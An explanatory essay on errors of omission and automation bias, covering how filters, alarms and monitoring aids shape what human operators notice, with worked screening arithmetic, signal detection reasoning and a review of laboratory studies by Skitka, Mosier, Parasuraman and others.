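# Errors of omission when automation decides what reaches the human operator

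## What an omission error is, and two ways it happens

An omission error is a person's failure to respond to a problem because an automated system did not announce it. Researchers studying airline cockpits began using the term in the 1990s. It applies wherever software monitors or sorts something for a person, such as alarms in a power station or posts queued for a content moderator.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes a screen she used in laboratory experiments. One quarter of it shows four gauges, each with a red zone at its upper and lower end. When a pointer enters a red zone, the person at the screen should press that gauge's button. Another quarter shows messages from an automated monitoring aid, which reports these events and recommends a response. The person also has other tasks, mainly keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. If a pointer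 enters a red zone and the aid gives no message, a person busy with the joystick may not look at the gauge. In that case, the person never presses the button, and the software returns the pointer to a safe value after ten seconds.

Now suppose everything is the same except that a designer, wanting a tidier screen, has made the gauge appear only when the monitoring aid registers it as out of range. The pointer enters the red, the aid fails to register it, and the gauge never appears. Again nobody presses anything, and a log of button presses would look the same as before. But in the first case a person could have caught the problem by glancing at the right corner of the screen, while here they could stare at the screen for the whole ten seconds and find nothing.

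### The terms

The visible gauge is an *unprompted case*, in which the automation did not flag the evidence but the person can still see it. The missing gauge is a *withheld case*, in which the automation removed the evidence before the person could see it. Skitka's wording, that people fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it, would cover both, although the gauges in her set-up always stayed on the screen.

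The monitoring aid can also make the opposite mistake and tell the person to press the button for a gauge whose pointer is in the normal range. Someone who presses it makes a *commission error*, which means following a wrong automated instruction or recommendation. Skitka told participants that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right, so anyone in doubt could check the aid against the instruments. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply both definitions to AI systems almost unchanged in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy brief.

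*Automation bias* is the habit behind both omission and commission errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, define it by the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information and weighing what they find. *Complacency*, which is closely related, means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, and so missing some of them. Kahn and colleagues quote an email that could serve as an example of someone missing what was in plain view. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's driver-assistance system and wrote that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

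Researchers do not always distinguish "complacency" from "automation bias". Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper on how people use and misuse automation, group failures of monitoring and biased decisions under "misuse", meaning overreliance. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the terms by how the automation fails, so that wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice brings out complacency. By that definition, an omission error would not be automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both, and this seems the most workable view.

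It also shows a limit of the whole vocabulary, because attention can explain a miss only if there was something to attend to. A person who never looked at a visible gauge may have been complacent. If the screen never showed the gauge, the miss gives no evidence of whether the person was complacent or watchful.

A *filter* is any automated step that decides which cases, alarms or facts a person sees. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims in a week and 20 of them are fraudulent. The *prevalence* of fraud, its share of all cases, is 2 percent. Software scores every claim from 0 to 100 and passes those above 70, the *threshold*, to an investigator. If 15 of the 20 fraudulent claims score above 70, the filter's *sensitivity* (also called recall), the share of real problems it detects, is 75 percent. The other five are *misses*, or false negatives. They are among the *cleared cases*, along with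 the honest claims that the filter correctly held back.

Lowering the threshold to 50 lets through perhaps 18 of the 20 fraudulent claims, but also many more honest claims that somebody has to read. The investigator has her own sensitivity too, since she may read a fraudulent claim and think it fine. That is also a miss, but she made it herself, with the evidence in front of her.

### From highlighting to summary

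Most real systems use some arrangement between leaving a gauge on the screen and taking it off. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sort automation by the job it takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying out an action. Filtering comes early in that sequence, so it can shape a decision that a person still makes without any advice from a machine on what to decide.

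The mildest intervention is highlighting, in which the system leaves everything in place and marks some of it with a colour, a box or a sound. A person could still find every problem unaided, and the only obstacle is that the marks draw attention elsewhere. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, recommends cueing the most important items when information must be updated quickly, but warns that wrong cues can have serious consequences. It also advises designers to make automated and non-automated cues equally prominent, so that people can gather confirming or contrary evidence before they act. A monitoring aid that flashes beside four small grey gauges would not follow this advice.

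Reordering is a stronger intervention. The system puts the cases it rates most urgent first, as the FAA recommends for long lists, to reduce the operator's visual load. The operator can still scroll to every case, but whether they reach the last ones depends on how much time they have. An investigator who can read fifty claims a day and gets a fresh list every morning will never reach the claim at position 400, so for her the effect is the same as if the system had withheld it.

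Automation can also hide material from the default screen but let the operator bring it up with a click or a query. The FAA accepts this for data that are not critical to the operation. Without a prompt, operators then find only what they think to ask for. People usually ask because something has made them suspicious, and the alert that failed to sound was meant to do that. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on control rooms in the process industries, that operators should not have to page between displays to learn about abnormal states in parts of the plant they are not currently thinking about. She also wanted at least one source permanently available for each type of information that does not map simply onto another. A hidden case is therefore close to an unprompted case for someone who knows the material exists and has time to retrieve it, and close to a withheld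 case for everyone else.

Removal leaves the operator no way to request the information. The missing gauge is an example, and so is alarm suppression in control rooms, which designers use deliberately to avoid flooding operators with alarms. A person could find the problem only by going outside the system, such as by walking over to the pump or taking a call from an angry customer, or by noticing a gap where they expected an entry. The FAA's discussion of data access also includes this option. Data may be available at all times, at the user's discretion, or "not at all if the user does not need information", which requires somebody to decide in advance what the user does not need.

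The strongest step is to replace the evidence with a summary. The person receives a new text or a single figure, such as one green light for four gauges or a paragraph for a forty-page file. Removal leaves the surviving cases in their original form, but a summary changes those as well. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell a fact that it left out from a fact that never existed. Without help, they could find little more than contradictions with what they already know.

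The order is not strict, because a summary with its sources one click away is a form of hiding with access. The FAA's rule for decision aids has that effect, since an aid that works from processed data should keep the underlying data visible or accessible for verification. In the same chapter, the FAA tells designers to present only the information essential to the immediate task. A designer can satisfy both rules by putting the rest behind a link, but whether anyone follows the link again depends on attention.

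### Where the idea came from

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem that "automation bias" names, though she did not use the phrase. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is watching the automatic system in case it goes wrong.

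She argues that people do this badly. Laboratory work on vigilance, which she traces to Norman Mackworth's studies published in 1950, indicated that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the source they are watching. People therefore cannot do the basic work of monitoring for rare abnormalities, so an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do it. But operators will not notice that the alarm system itself has failed if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Having them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. She recommends "alarms on alarms" where someone must notice a rare event quickly, but concedes that a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse people.

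Bainbridge raised a further objection, which applies more strongly to software that makes judgements than to a simple gauge. If a computer decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

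The term "automation bias" came into use in the following decade. Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied pilots and students who used automated aids. The term appears in the title of a 1996 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, and Skitka's report to NASA reviews four years of their joint work on the bias. They turned Bainbridge's general worry into two errors that an experimenter could count.

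### Why a withheld miss traces to a design decision

A person who overlooks a visible gauge could check it more often, be given less to do with the joystick, or learn more about where the monitoring aid tends to fail. A designer could also make the gauge harder to ignore. Kahn and colleagues look for the causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organisation. For users, they recommend qualification standards that ensure people understand the system's limits.

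Better training helps an operator whose gauge is missing from the display only if it teaches them to look somewhere other than the screen. People had settled the outcome before the pointer moved, when they decided to show only out-of-range gauges, chose the measurements the aid would use to identify them, set the limit, and provided no way to call up the rest. The people who make such design decisions need not be engineers. A manager makes one by raising a threshold to shorten a queue, a buyer makes one by leaving the factory setting unchanged, and an operator makes one for themselves by muting a channel.

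Such decisions are not always mistakes. According to the FAA's chapter, too much information at once clutters a display and makes visual search difficult, and the insurer with 1,000 claims and one investigator cannot show her everything. A threshold of 70 lets some fraud through but leaves few enough claims for her to read, which may be a good tradeoff. The investigator cannot judge whether it is, because she does not receive the cases she would need to see. Good records of designers' errors were also hard to find when Bainbridge wrote. She thought such errors could be a major source of operating problems, and reported that people who had collected data on them were reluctant to publish because the figures were so hard to interpret.

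Automation can also hide evidence of a failure while every gauge remains on display. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting against it. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, the controller may open the inlet valve a little wider each hour. The level gauge is accurate, but it reads normal until the valve can open no further, so even an operator who checked it every minute would not detect the leak before then. Bainbridge makes a similar point about displays that show only the data relevant to one mode of operation, because an interface ideal for normal conditions can hide the development of abnormal ones. In both cases, her remedies are the designer's responsibility. The automatic system should monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement, and when it fails it should fail obviously.

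## The arithmetic and theory of a filter working with a person

The insurer who passes only high-scoring claims to an investigator gives up some fraud in exchange for a queue she can finish. Three numbers decide how good that bargain is. Let s be the filter's sensitivity, h₁ the share of flagged problems that the person goes on to detect, and h₀ the share of unflagged problems that the person detects anyway. Between them, filter and person find this share of all the real problems:

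s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₀

The first term counts problems that the filter flags and the person confirms. The second counts problems that the filter misses and the person notices without a prompt. If the filter doesn't show the person the cases it clears, h₀ is zero, so the second term disappears.

Suppose 100,000 cases arrive and 500 of them are real problems. The filter catches 92 percent of the problems, which is 460, and also flags 10 percent of the 99,500 harmless cases, which is 9,950. Reviewers therefore receive 10,410 cases. The filter clears the other 89,590, including 40 real problems. Suppose also that reviewers detect 90 percent of the problems in the cases they read with full attention.

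| Arrangement | Cases read in full | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, reviewers read everything | 100,000 | 450 |
| Filter flags cases, cleared cases stay visible, reviewers catch half of the 40 | 10,410 | 434 |
| Filter withholds cleared cases | 10,410 | 414 |
| No filter, reviewers read a random sample | 10,410 | about 47 |

Reviewers find 36 fewer problems when the filter withholds the cases it clears than when they read everything. The filter clears 40 problems, and reviewers would have found 36 of them at their usual rate of 90 percent. When the cleared cases stay on the screen, reviewers still find only 20 of the 40, because nothing prompts them to look. So 16 of the 36 losses come from inattention, and the other 20 come from taking the cases off the screen.

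But few organisations can read 100,000 cases. If the staff can read 10,410, a random sample of that size contains about 52 problems, of which they find 47. With the filter they find 414, almost nine times as many. They would have to read 92,000 cases to find that many without it, so the filter reduces detections only if the staff could otherwise read more than that.

The example assumes that the 40 cleared problems are no harder for a person to catch than the other 460, which is probably wrong in most applications. Suppose the filter tends to miss faint or unusual cases, and people find those hard as well, so that even a careful reader would catch only 20 of the 40. Withholding them then loses 20 detections instead of 36. If the filter instead misses things any person would see at once, the loss rises towards 40. Nobody can tell from a vendor's figure for s which of these is true. Finding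 out requires people to read a sample of the cleared cases, which is also how an organisation would estimate s.

A filter that withholds cases can beat full reading only if it makes people better at the cases they do see. Reviewers spared 89,590 harmless-looking files might read the rest with more care. They would need to detect about 98 percent of the problems in the flagged files to beat the 450 found by full reading, and they could never find more than the 460 those files contain.

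### Moving the threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a filter can tell real problems from harmless cases and where its threshold is set. A figure such as "92 percent" combines the two. The filter gives every case a score. Real problems score higher on average, but the two distributions overlap. The filter's ability to tell them apart is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold is the score a case must reach to be flagged. Moving it changes which errors the filter makes, but not how much the distributions overlap.

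If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, a filter that catches 92 percent of problems and flags 10 percent of harmless cases has a d′ of about 2.7. Keeping that fixed and moving only the threshold gives:

| Threshold | Problems flagged | Cases to read | Problems cleared | Problems found at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | about 3,640 | 100 | 360 |
| As in the example | 460 | 10,410 | 40 | 414 |
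| Loose | 490 | about 26,700 | 10 | 441 |

As the filter gets looser, reviewers read more extra cases for each extra problem that reaches them. They read about 113 going from the strict setting to the middle one, and about 540 going from the middle setting to the loose one.

The right-hand column also assumes that the reviewers can keep up. If they can read only 10,410 of the 26,700 cases at the loose setting, and take them in order of arrival, they find about 172 problems, well under half of what they found at the less sensitive setting. Reading in order of score would avoid this loss, because the 10,410 highest-scoring cases are the same ones they read at the less sensitive setting. If they get through all 26,700 but grow tired or careless, so that h₁ falls from 90 percent to below about 84 percent, they find no more problems than they did at the less sensitive setting.

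Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automatic alarm in a factory, cockpit or power-plant control room as two noisy channels observing the same process. The channels are partly correlated, so what misleads the alarm sometimes misleads the operator too. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to best balance detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, but in the model this setting is not the best for the alarm and operator together. Their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring, so Sorkin and Woods recommended taking the operator's workload into account when choosing the threshold, and expected large gains from doing so.

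Designers tend to set loose thresholds because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that this can backfire, because operators who hear many false alarms start to ignore the true ones. On their reading of Sorkin and Woods, the operator and filter together outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Low prevalence makes this hard to achieve. At the middle setting above, the filter wrongly flags only one harmless case in ten, yet just 4.4 percent of the cases in the reviewers' queue are real problems.

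Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon synthesized earlier experiments and estimated that aids stop helping below about 70 percent reliability, meaning the share of an aid's verdicts that are right. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75 percent, and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that point even when they would do better to ignore it.

This estimate doesn't carry over easily to screening. The filter in the example is right in about 90 percent of cases, well above the line, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right in about 99.5 percent. The estimate also concerns people who could fall back on the evidence in front of them, which a reviewer can't do for cases the filter withholds.

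### Reliance and compliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer called a person's response to an alarm *compliance* when it sounds and *reliance* when it doesn't. His example was a cockpit warning of carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. A pilot who acts when the warning comes on is complying, and one who does nothing about ice because the warning is off is relying. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

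An ideal decision-maker would base compliance on how often a warning is correct (the positive predictive value) and reliance on how often silence is correct (the negative predictive value). In the 100,000-case example, these values are 4.4 percent and about 99.96 percent, so a reviewer would be right to doubt any particular flag and to feel comfortable with any particular cleared case.

The odds of a real problem are about 1 to 22 among flagged cases and about 1 to 2,240 among cleared cases. If a missed problem does the same harm in both groups, and the reviewer's own evidence is independent of the filter's, the reviewer should require evidence about a hundred times as strong to act on a cleared case as on a flagged one. The reviewer is therefore right to treat the absence of a flag as information, but doing so guarantees that some real problems with middling evidence will be missed. According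 to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people shift their standard of evidence in the direction of the aid's verdict, but by less than they should.

Researchers dispute whether reliance and compliance are separate in people's minds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge made deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 60 percent of trials. One of these poor aids never missed a failure but gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

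Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered much worse than those with the perfect aid. Their average tracking error before any alarm was 243, against 131 or less in the groups with a perfect aid or none, evidently because they were watching the gauge even when the aid was silent. If the two habits were independent, they should have ignored the gauge at those times, since the aid's silence was always correct. Misses had a narrower effect, in that students whose aid missed most failures also steered worse than those with the perfect aid but responded just as fast when their aid did sound, in about 0.4 seconds.

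Dixon and colleagues offered several explanations. Frequent alarms may be distracting. Operators may have been looking at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alarm. Or perhaps false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the aid is bad in general, without distinguishing its two kinds of error.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, casts some doubt on the last idea. The researchers showed 60 students blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and asked whether each grid contained a 3. Before each grid, a red cue indicated "threat" or a green cue "no threat". The cues were equally visible and either could be wrong, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so false alarms were no more conspicuous than misses. The asymmetry still appeared. Changing how often the green cue was right,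 from 75 to 95 percent, had no detectable effect on how students treated the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75 percent of the time, students gave no weight to the green cue either, although it was right 90 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on a system's silence as soon as they doubt the system for any reason.

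Meyer's distinction seems worth keeping as an account of what people should do, but as a description of what they actually do, it holds in only one direction. The evidence for this comes from small groups of students. The test of the green cue's effect on compliance compared 30 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Studies disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more damage. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do. Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite conclusion from two experiments in which student pilots flew a tracking task and watched for conflicting air traffic. When there were four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied with the alerts less than when the two errors were equally common, but they detected conflicts more accurately and flew better.

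The designs differ enough that both findings could be right. About 72 percent of the alarms were true in the false-alarm-prone version of the traffic display, compared with about 56 percent in the gauge experiment. Perhaps people tolerate the first level but not the second. Both are far above the 4.4 percent in the screening example, because experimenters make about half of trials real events to get enough data. Neither result is therefore a sound basis for predicting how a reviewer will treat a queue in which 22 out of 23 cases are harmless.

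The disagreement also matters less when a filter hides the cases it clears. A student who distrusted the aid could look at the gauge more often, though this would make their steering somewhat worse. A reviewer who distrusts such a filter can only change how they treat the cases it flags.

### How much checking is enough

Calling someone complacent implies that they checked too rarely, but people who make the accusation usually do not say how often the person should have checked. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, made this point in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). If a system almost never fails and the person has other work to do, the best policy is to check it rarely. Someone who follows that policy will miss some failures, so misses alone do not prove complacency. An investigator has to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the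 person fell below it. Moray called checking at about the right rate "eutactic". Someone who checks more than that is a sceptic, and neglects other work as a result.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each look at a gauge causes a loss k by taking attention from other work, unannounced failures occur at a rate of λ per second, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed causes a loss L. Someone who looks every T seconds loses k/T per second by looking and, on average, λLT/2 per second by noticing failures late. The total loss is lowest when T = √(2k/(λL)).

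Suppose a look takes two seconds of work, each second a failure lasts does as much harm as losing ten seconds of work, and the aid lets through one failure in ten hours. The best interval between looks is then two minutes. If the manufacturer makes the aid a hundred times more reliable, the best interval grows to twenty minutes, and a perfectly rational operator will take ten times as long on average to notice the rare failure that gets through. If that failure does its harm in the first ten seconds, the operator will almost certainly notice it too late, despite having made no error.

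Moray's argument is hard to apply because the operator needs to know λ, and someone who has never seen the aid fail has little to estimate it from. L may be enormous, as in a reactor or an airliner, and then even very rare failures justify frequent checks. Operators may also value L differently from the people their decisions affect. So the optimal rate can be hard to agree on, and a manager who wants more checking can always justify it by assuming a bigger loss. This is a reason to state the assumptions before blaming anybody. Wickens and Dixon had a similar doubt about complacency. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports their view that operators often know an aid is unreliable and depend on it anyway, to keep mental capacity free for other tasks when the workload is high.

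For withheld cases no value of T is better than another, and the calculation passes to whoever decides how many cleared cases to sample.

### How a tool changes the person who uses it

So far we have treated h₁ and h₀ as numbers that can be set separately from s, but in practice the tool affects both. Alberdi and colleagues, safety engineers and a psychologist at City University London, tried to show how in a diagram of the causes and effects that lead a person to miss a target. They drew largely on their own study of computer-aided detection for mammograms, in which software marks areas of a breast X-ray that might show cancer and a clinician decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The clinician always has the whole X-ray, so the diagram covers only unprompted cases and the ways h₀, and sometimes h₁, can fall.

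The miss has three immediate causes. The first is *reduced search*, in which the clinician stops before examining the whole image and never looks at the part containing the cancer. The second is *explicit misuse* of the prompts as a diagnosis. The designers meant a prompt only as an instruction to look at that spot, and the absence of one had no medical meaning. Under the procedure, a clinician who had already decided on a recall was not allowed to cancel it after seeing the software's output. Someone who cancels because the software marked nothing has broken that rule and could recognise that they had.

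The third cause, a *raised threshold* for acting without a prompt, is harder to detect. The clinician looks in the right place and sees a moderately suspicious feature, but does not act on it. Without the software, the clinician might have recalled the woman to be safe. No rule forbids this, and the clinician may not notice the change.

In the diagram, several routes lead to these three causes, and any one route is enough. In the most familiar one, a clinician trusts the software more than their own eye for some type of feature, so they hand over responsibility and search less. This is what people mean when they attribute omission errors to complacency, and the usual remedy is to warn users against it.

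But a person can make the same miss without trusting the tool at all. A more sensitive tool usually produces more false prompts, and each one takes time to examine and dismiss. Radiologists are known to worry about why a particular prompt is there. Under time pressure and overload, the person then cuts the search short and misses something while paying the tool too much attention. A miss can happen even when the software gave correct advice. If a true prompt sits in a cluster of obviously false ones, the reader may dismiss the whole cluster, and a problem that the filter caught is lost through h₁.

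Other routes to these errors depend on reasonable learning. Users discover that a tool with many spurious prompts rarely leaves a real target unmarked, so they search unmarked areas less. They also know that a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women. If prompts lead them to recall some women they otherwise wouldn't have, they have to be stricter about recalling others, and it is sensible to be stricter about cases without a prompt. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", and accept that such users may miss fewer cancers in total than before, while missing some they would once have caught.

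Distrusting the tool does not protect people either. A person may try less hard just from knowing that a computer is also checking, as people do in groups when they share responsibility. When a case is very uncertain and they have nothing better to consult, people rely on a tool even if they doubt its reliability. The City group reports evidence of this from its own study, with cancers that were difficult to detect.

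All this makes the effects of remedies hard to predict. Suppose a hospital believes that its clinicians search less because they have learned to take the absence of prompts to mean "no cancer", so it requires them to search the image and log a provisional decision before the software shows its prompts. Alberdi and colleagues point out that the extra step takes time, and time pressure itself causes clinicians to search less, so the rule might achieve nothing or make matters worse. It might also work as intended but prevent few missed cancers, if most of the extra misses come from the raised threshold. A clinician could search every image completely, see the faint feature, and still log "no recall" because the software has yet to show its prompts.

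The diagram has no numbers, so finding out which route matters most in a particular workplace requires measurements taken there. Its authors consider it incomplete and offer it mainly to keep designers from fixing one obvious cause and overlooking the others. They also doubt that designers can remove every harmful effect, because some of the mechanisms are part of how people respond to any cue. Designers therefore have to trade gains against losses, and the two may fall on different people. An aid could lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, or it could help most doctors perform better while making a few perform worse. In the 100,000-case example, the total of 434 would be the same whether the 66 missed problems were scattered at random or nearly all occurred in one kind of patient.

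## Laboratory experiments on events the automation did not announce

To show that automation causes omission errors, a researcher has to know how many of the same events people would have missed without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using the screen with four gauges, a joystick task and a monitoring aid. Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in more detail.

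Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights lasting 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Half had the aid and half had only the instruments. Over the eight flights, 100 events required a response, or about one every 40 seconds. In 56 of them a single gauge went into the red, and in 22 several gauges did so at once. In the other 22, the student's aircraft symbol passed a marker on a map and the student had to press a button to simulate a radio call. The aid announced 88 events correctly, gave a wrong instruction on six and did not announce the other six.

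The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, or 41 percent. The unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Both groups had every gauge and marker on the screen, and the aided students knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right. The difference therefore comes from having an aid that usually announces events, not from a general difficulty in watching gauges.

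The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on these six events as 65 percent, but the report's own mean of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59 percent. The 65 percent figure probably came from the results for wrong instructions, which the aided students followed on 3.92 of six occasions, or 65 percent. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published paper, gives error rates of 41 percent when the automation was silent and 65 percent when its instructions were wrong, which supports this explanation.

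### What the aid gained and lost

The aided students still did better overall. The breakdown below comes from the means in Skitka's report, except for the unaided figure in the third row, which is calculated by subtraction.

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
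| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. According to the published paper's abstract, unaided participants outperformed aided ones on a monitoring task. That is true of the twelve events where the aid failed, but not of all 100 events taken together.

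If these rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop being worth having when it got about one event in five wrong, with its errors split evenly between failing to announce an event and giving a bad instruction. This estimate treats every event as equally important. An aid that helps with dozens of routine radio calls but causes one missed engine fire does more harm than good, even though it increases the number of correct button presses.

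The 3 percent figure also makes unaided people look better than they were. They responded correctly to only 82 percent of the ordinary events, and they probably did so well on the six silent ones in large part because of the scoring. Skitka counted a silent event as missed only if the student did nothing at all, so a student who pressed the wrong button avoided a miss. The same rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it does mean that 97 percent can't be read as the rate at which unaided people respond correctly.

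The supposedly complacent students who used the aid still found 59 percent of the problems it did not flag (this share is h₀), because they could see the gauges and the map. All the experiments in this literature leave the evidence visible, so they cannot provide an estimate of h₀ for cases the automation withholds.

The students underestimated the aid but still left much of the watching to it. It notified them of 94 percent of events, while their average estimate in a questionnaire was 81 percent. This makes it less clear that they trusted the aid too much. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more silent events (a correlation of 0.44), as did those who thought it made their responses more accurate. Those who estimated that it gave more bad instructions tended to miss fewer. Skitka's text reverses this last relationship, but the table of correlations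 is clear. These correlations come from 39 students who answered after the task, so missing events, or not knowing that they had missed them, could have shaped their answers.

Skitka told Aviation Today that the errors arose partly because people make less effort when they share a task. She also suggested that people take short cuts when they can, and defer to a machine they think is cleverer than they are. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Aided students kept the joystick target no better centred than unaided ones and rated the session just as difficult, which counts against the idea that the aid freed them to do something else better.

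In a later experiment with 144 students, designed mainly to compare one-person and two-person crews, the average was 1.85 misses out of six events that the automation did not announce. The experiment had no unaided group, but it suggests that the original result was not due to chance.

### Why other work matters

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what happens when an automated aid's reliability changes over time. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to step in when the automation missed a malfunction.

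For some participants the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 56 percent or about 88 percent. For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected 33 percent of the malfunctions the automation missed when its level was constant, and 82 percent when it changed. This difference took about 20 minutes to appear.

The constant condition included people whose automation was poor from beginning to end, so learned trust in a good system can't fully explain the first group's behavior. People may settle into a fixed routine when an aid's reliability is steady, and have more reason to go back to the gauges when it keeps changing. This is hard to apply in practice, since a monitoring system that deliberately gets worse every ten minutes would not be sold.

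In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel management tasks. People then detected nearly all the failures, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant. The gauges were no easier to read, but nothing else competed for the person's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* therefore treats competing manual tasks as a condition for complacency. A person with only one screen to watch may grow bored, as Bainbridge feared, but that is a different problem from complacency.

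This helps explain an earlier null result. In *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested whether controllers who rely on computer aids become worse at noticing the aids' infrequent failures. Participants watched simulated air traffic for two hours, with or without an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft, and the aid failed twice. Participants with the aid were slower to respond to the first failure but otherwise coped about as well as those without it. Participants had no second task, so they were free to keep looking at the traffic. The result does not settle the question, though, because two failures per person provide little data, and an experiment that small could miss a moderate effect.

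*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviewed studies of people detecting system failures and called the comparisons between automatic and manual control sparse and contradictory. In one experiment by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator with no outside visibility. They missed failures only when they were flying the affected axis by hand rather than leaving it to the autopilot. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found the opposite in simpler tracking tasks. People who were steering detected changes in the system's behaviour faster and more accurately than people who were only watching it steer.

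William Rouse, an engineer who studied how people control machines, suggested a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. He proposed that steering helps people detect a failure if it gives them direct cues and they have enough attention to spare to use them. Otherwise, it only adds work. A student following a target with a joystick can feel the system stop responding normally, but a pilot landing blind in a gusting wind has little attention to spare.

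Wickens and Kessel also found that the kind of extra work mattered. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures in a system they were watching, but a second steering task did not. When people steered the system themselves, the second steering task impaired detection instead. So "high workload" is too crude a predictor of when people will miss failures. An operator monitoring a system may notice a silent failure while their hands are busy with another task, yet miss it while working out a fuel calculation.

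Unlike the gauge experiments, these studies involve an autopilot that flies the aircraft, so its failures usually change how the aircraft behaves. A monitoring aid that gives no alert leaves everything looking as it did before. Vreuls and colleagues, whose 1968 work Gawron summarises, came close to comparing the two by making autopilots fail in different ways on the final approach to landing. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot slowly steered off course, but 39 of 216 in which it stopped controlling the aircraft. Without a caution light, pilots who noticed the failure took about 16 seconds when the autopilot stopped controlling and 7 seconds when it steered off course. A caution light reduced misses, but it can do so only if it detects the failure that the autopilot does not.

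### One failure in a session

Airlines would soon stop using an aid that missed 12 percent of malfunctions, let alone 44 percent. Experimenters make the aid fail often because they need enough failures to calculate each participant's detection rate. As a result, participants see the aid fail repeatedly and have more reason to check it than most operators do.

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman used automation that missed one malfunction, either early or late in a 30-minute session, and otherwise worked without fault. Among participants who also had to steer and manage fuel, only about half noticed the malfunction, and fewer noticed when it came late. This is probably the laboratory result that comes closest to a working control room. However, each participant contributes only one yes or no, and chance can lead someone who checks often to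 miss the failure or a careless person to catch it. The experiment can therefore estimate how many people miss a first failure, but it is weak evidence of how well any individual monitors.

A technician might work beside an alarm for ten years before it misses something, far longer than the half hour in the laboratory. Gawron reports an experiment in which people detected fewer automation failures as the automation became more reliable. Extrapolating from that result suggests that the technician would be less likely than the students to notice the miss, but nobody has measured how far the trend continues. She also knows her plant, and may notice a strange noise or an odd reading that a student would ignore.

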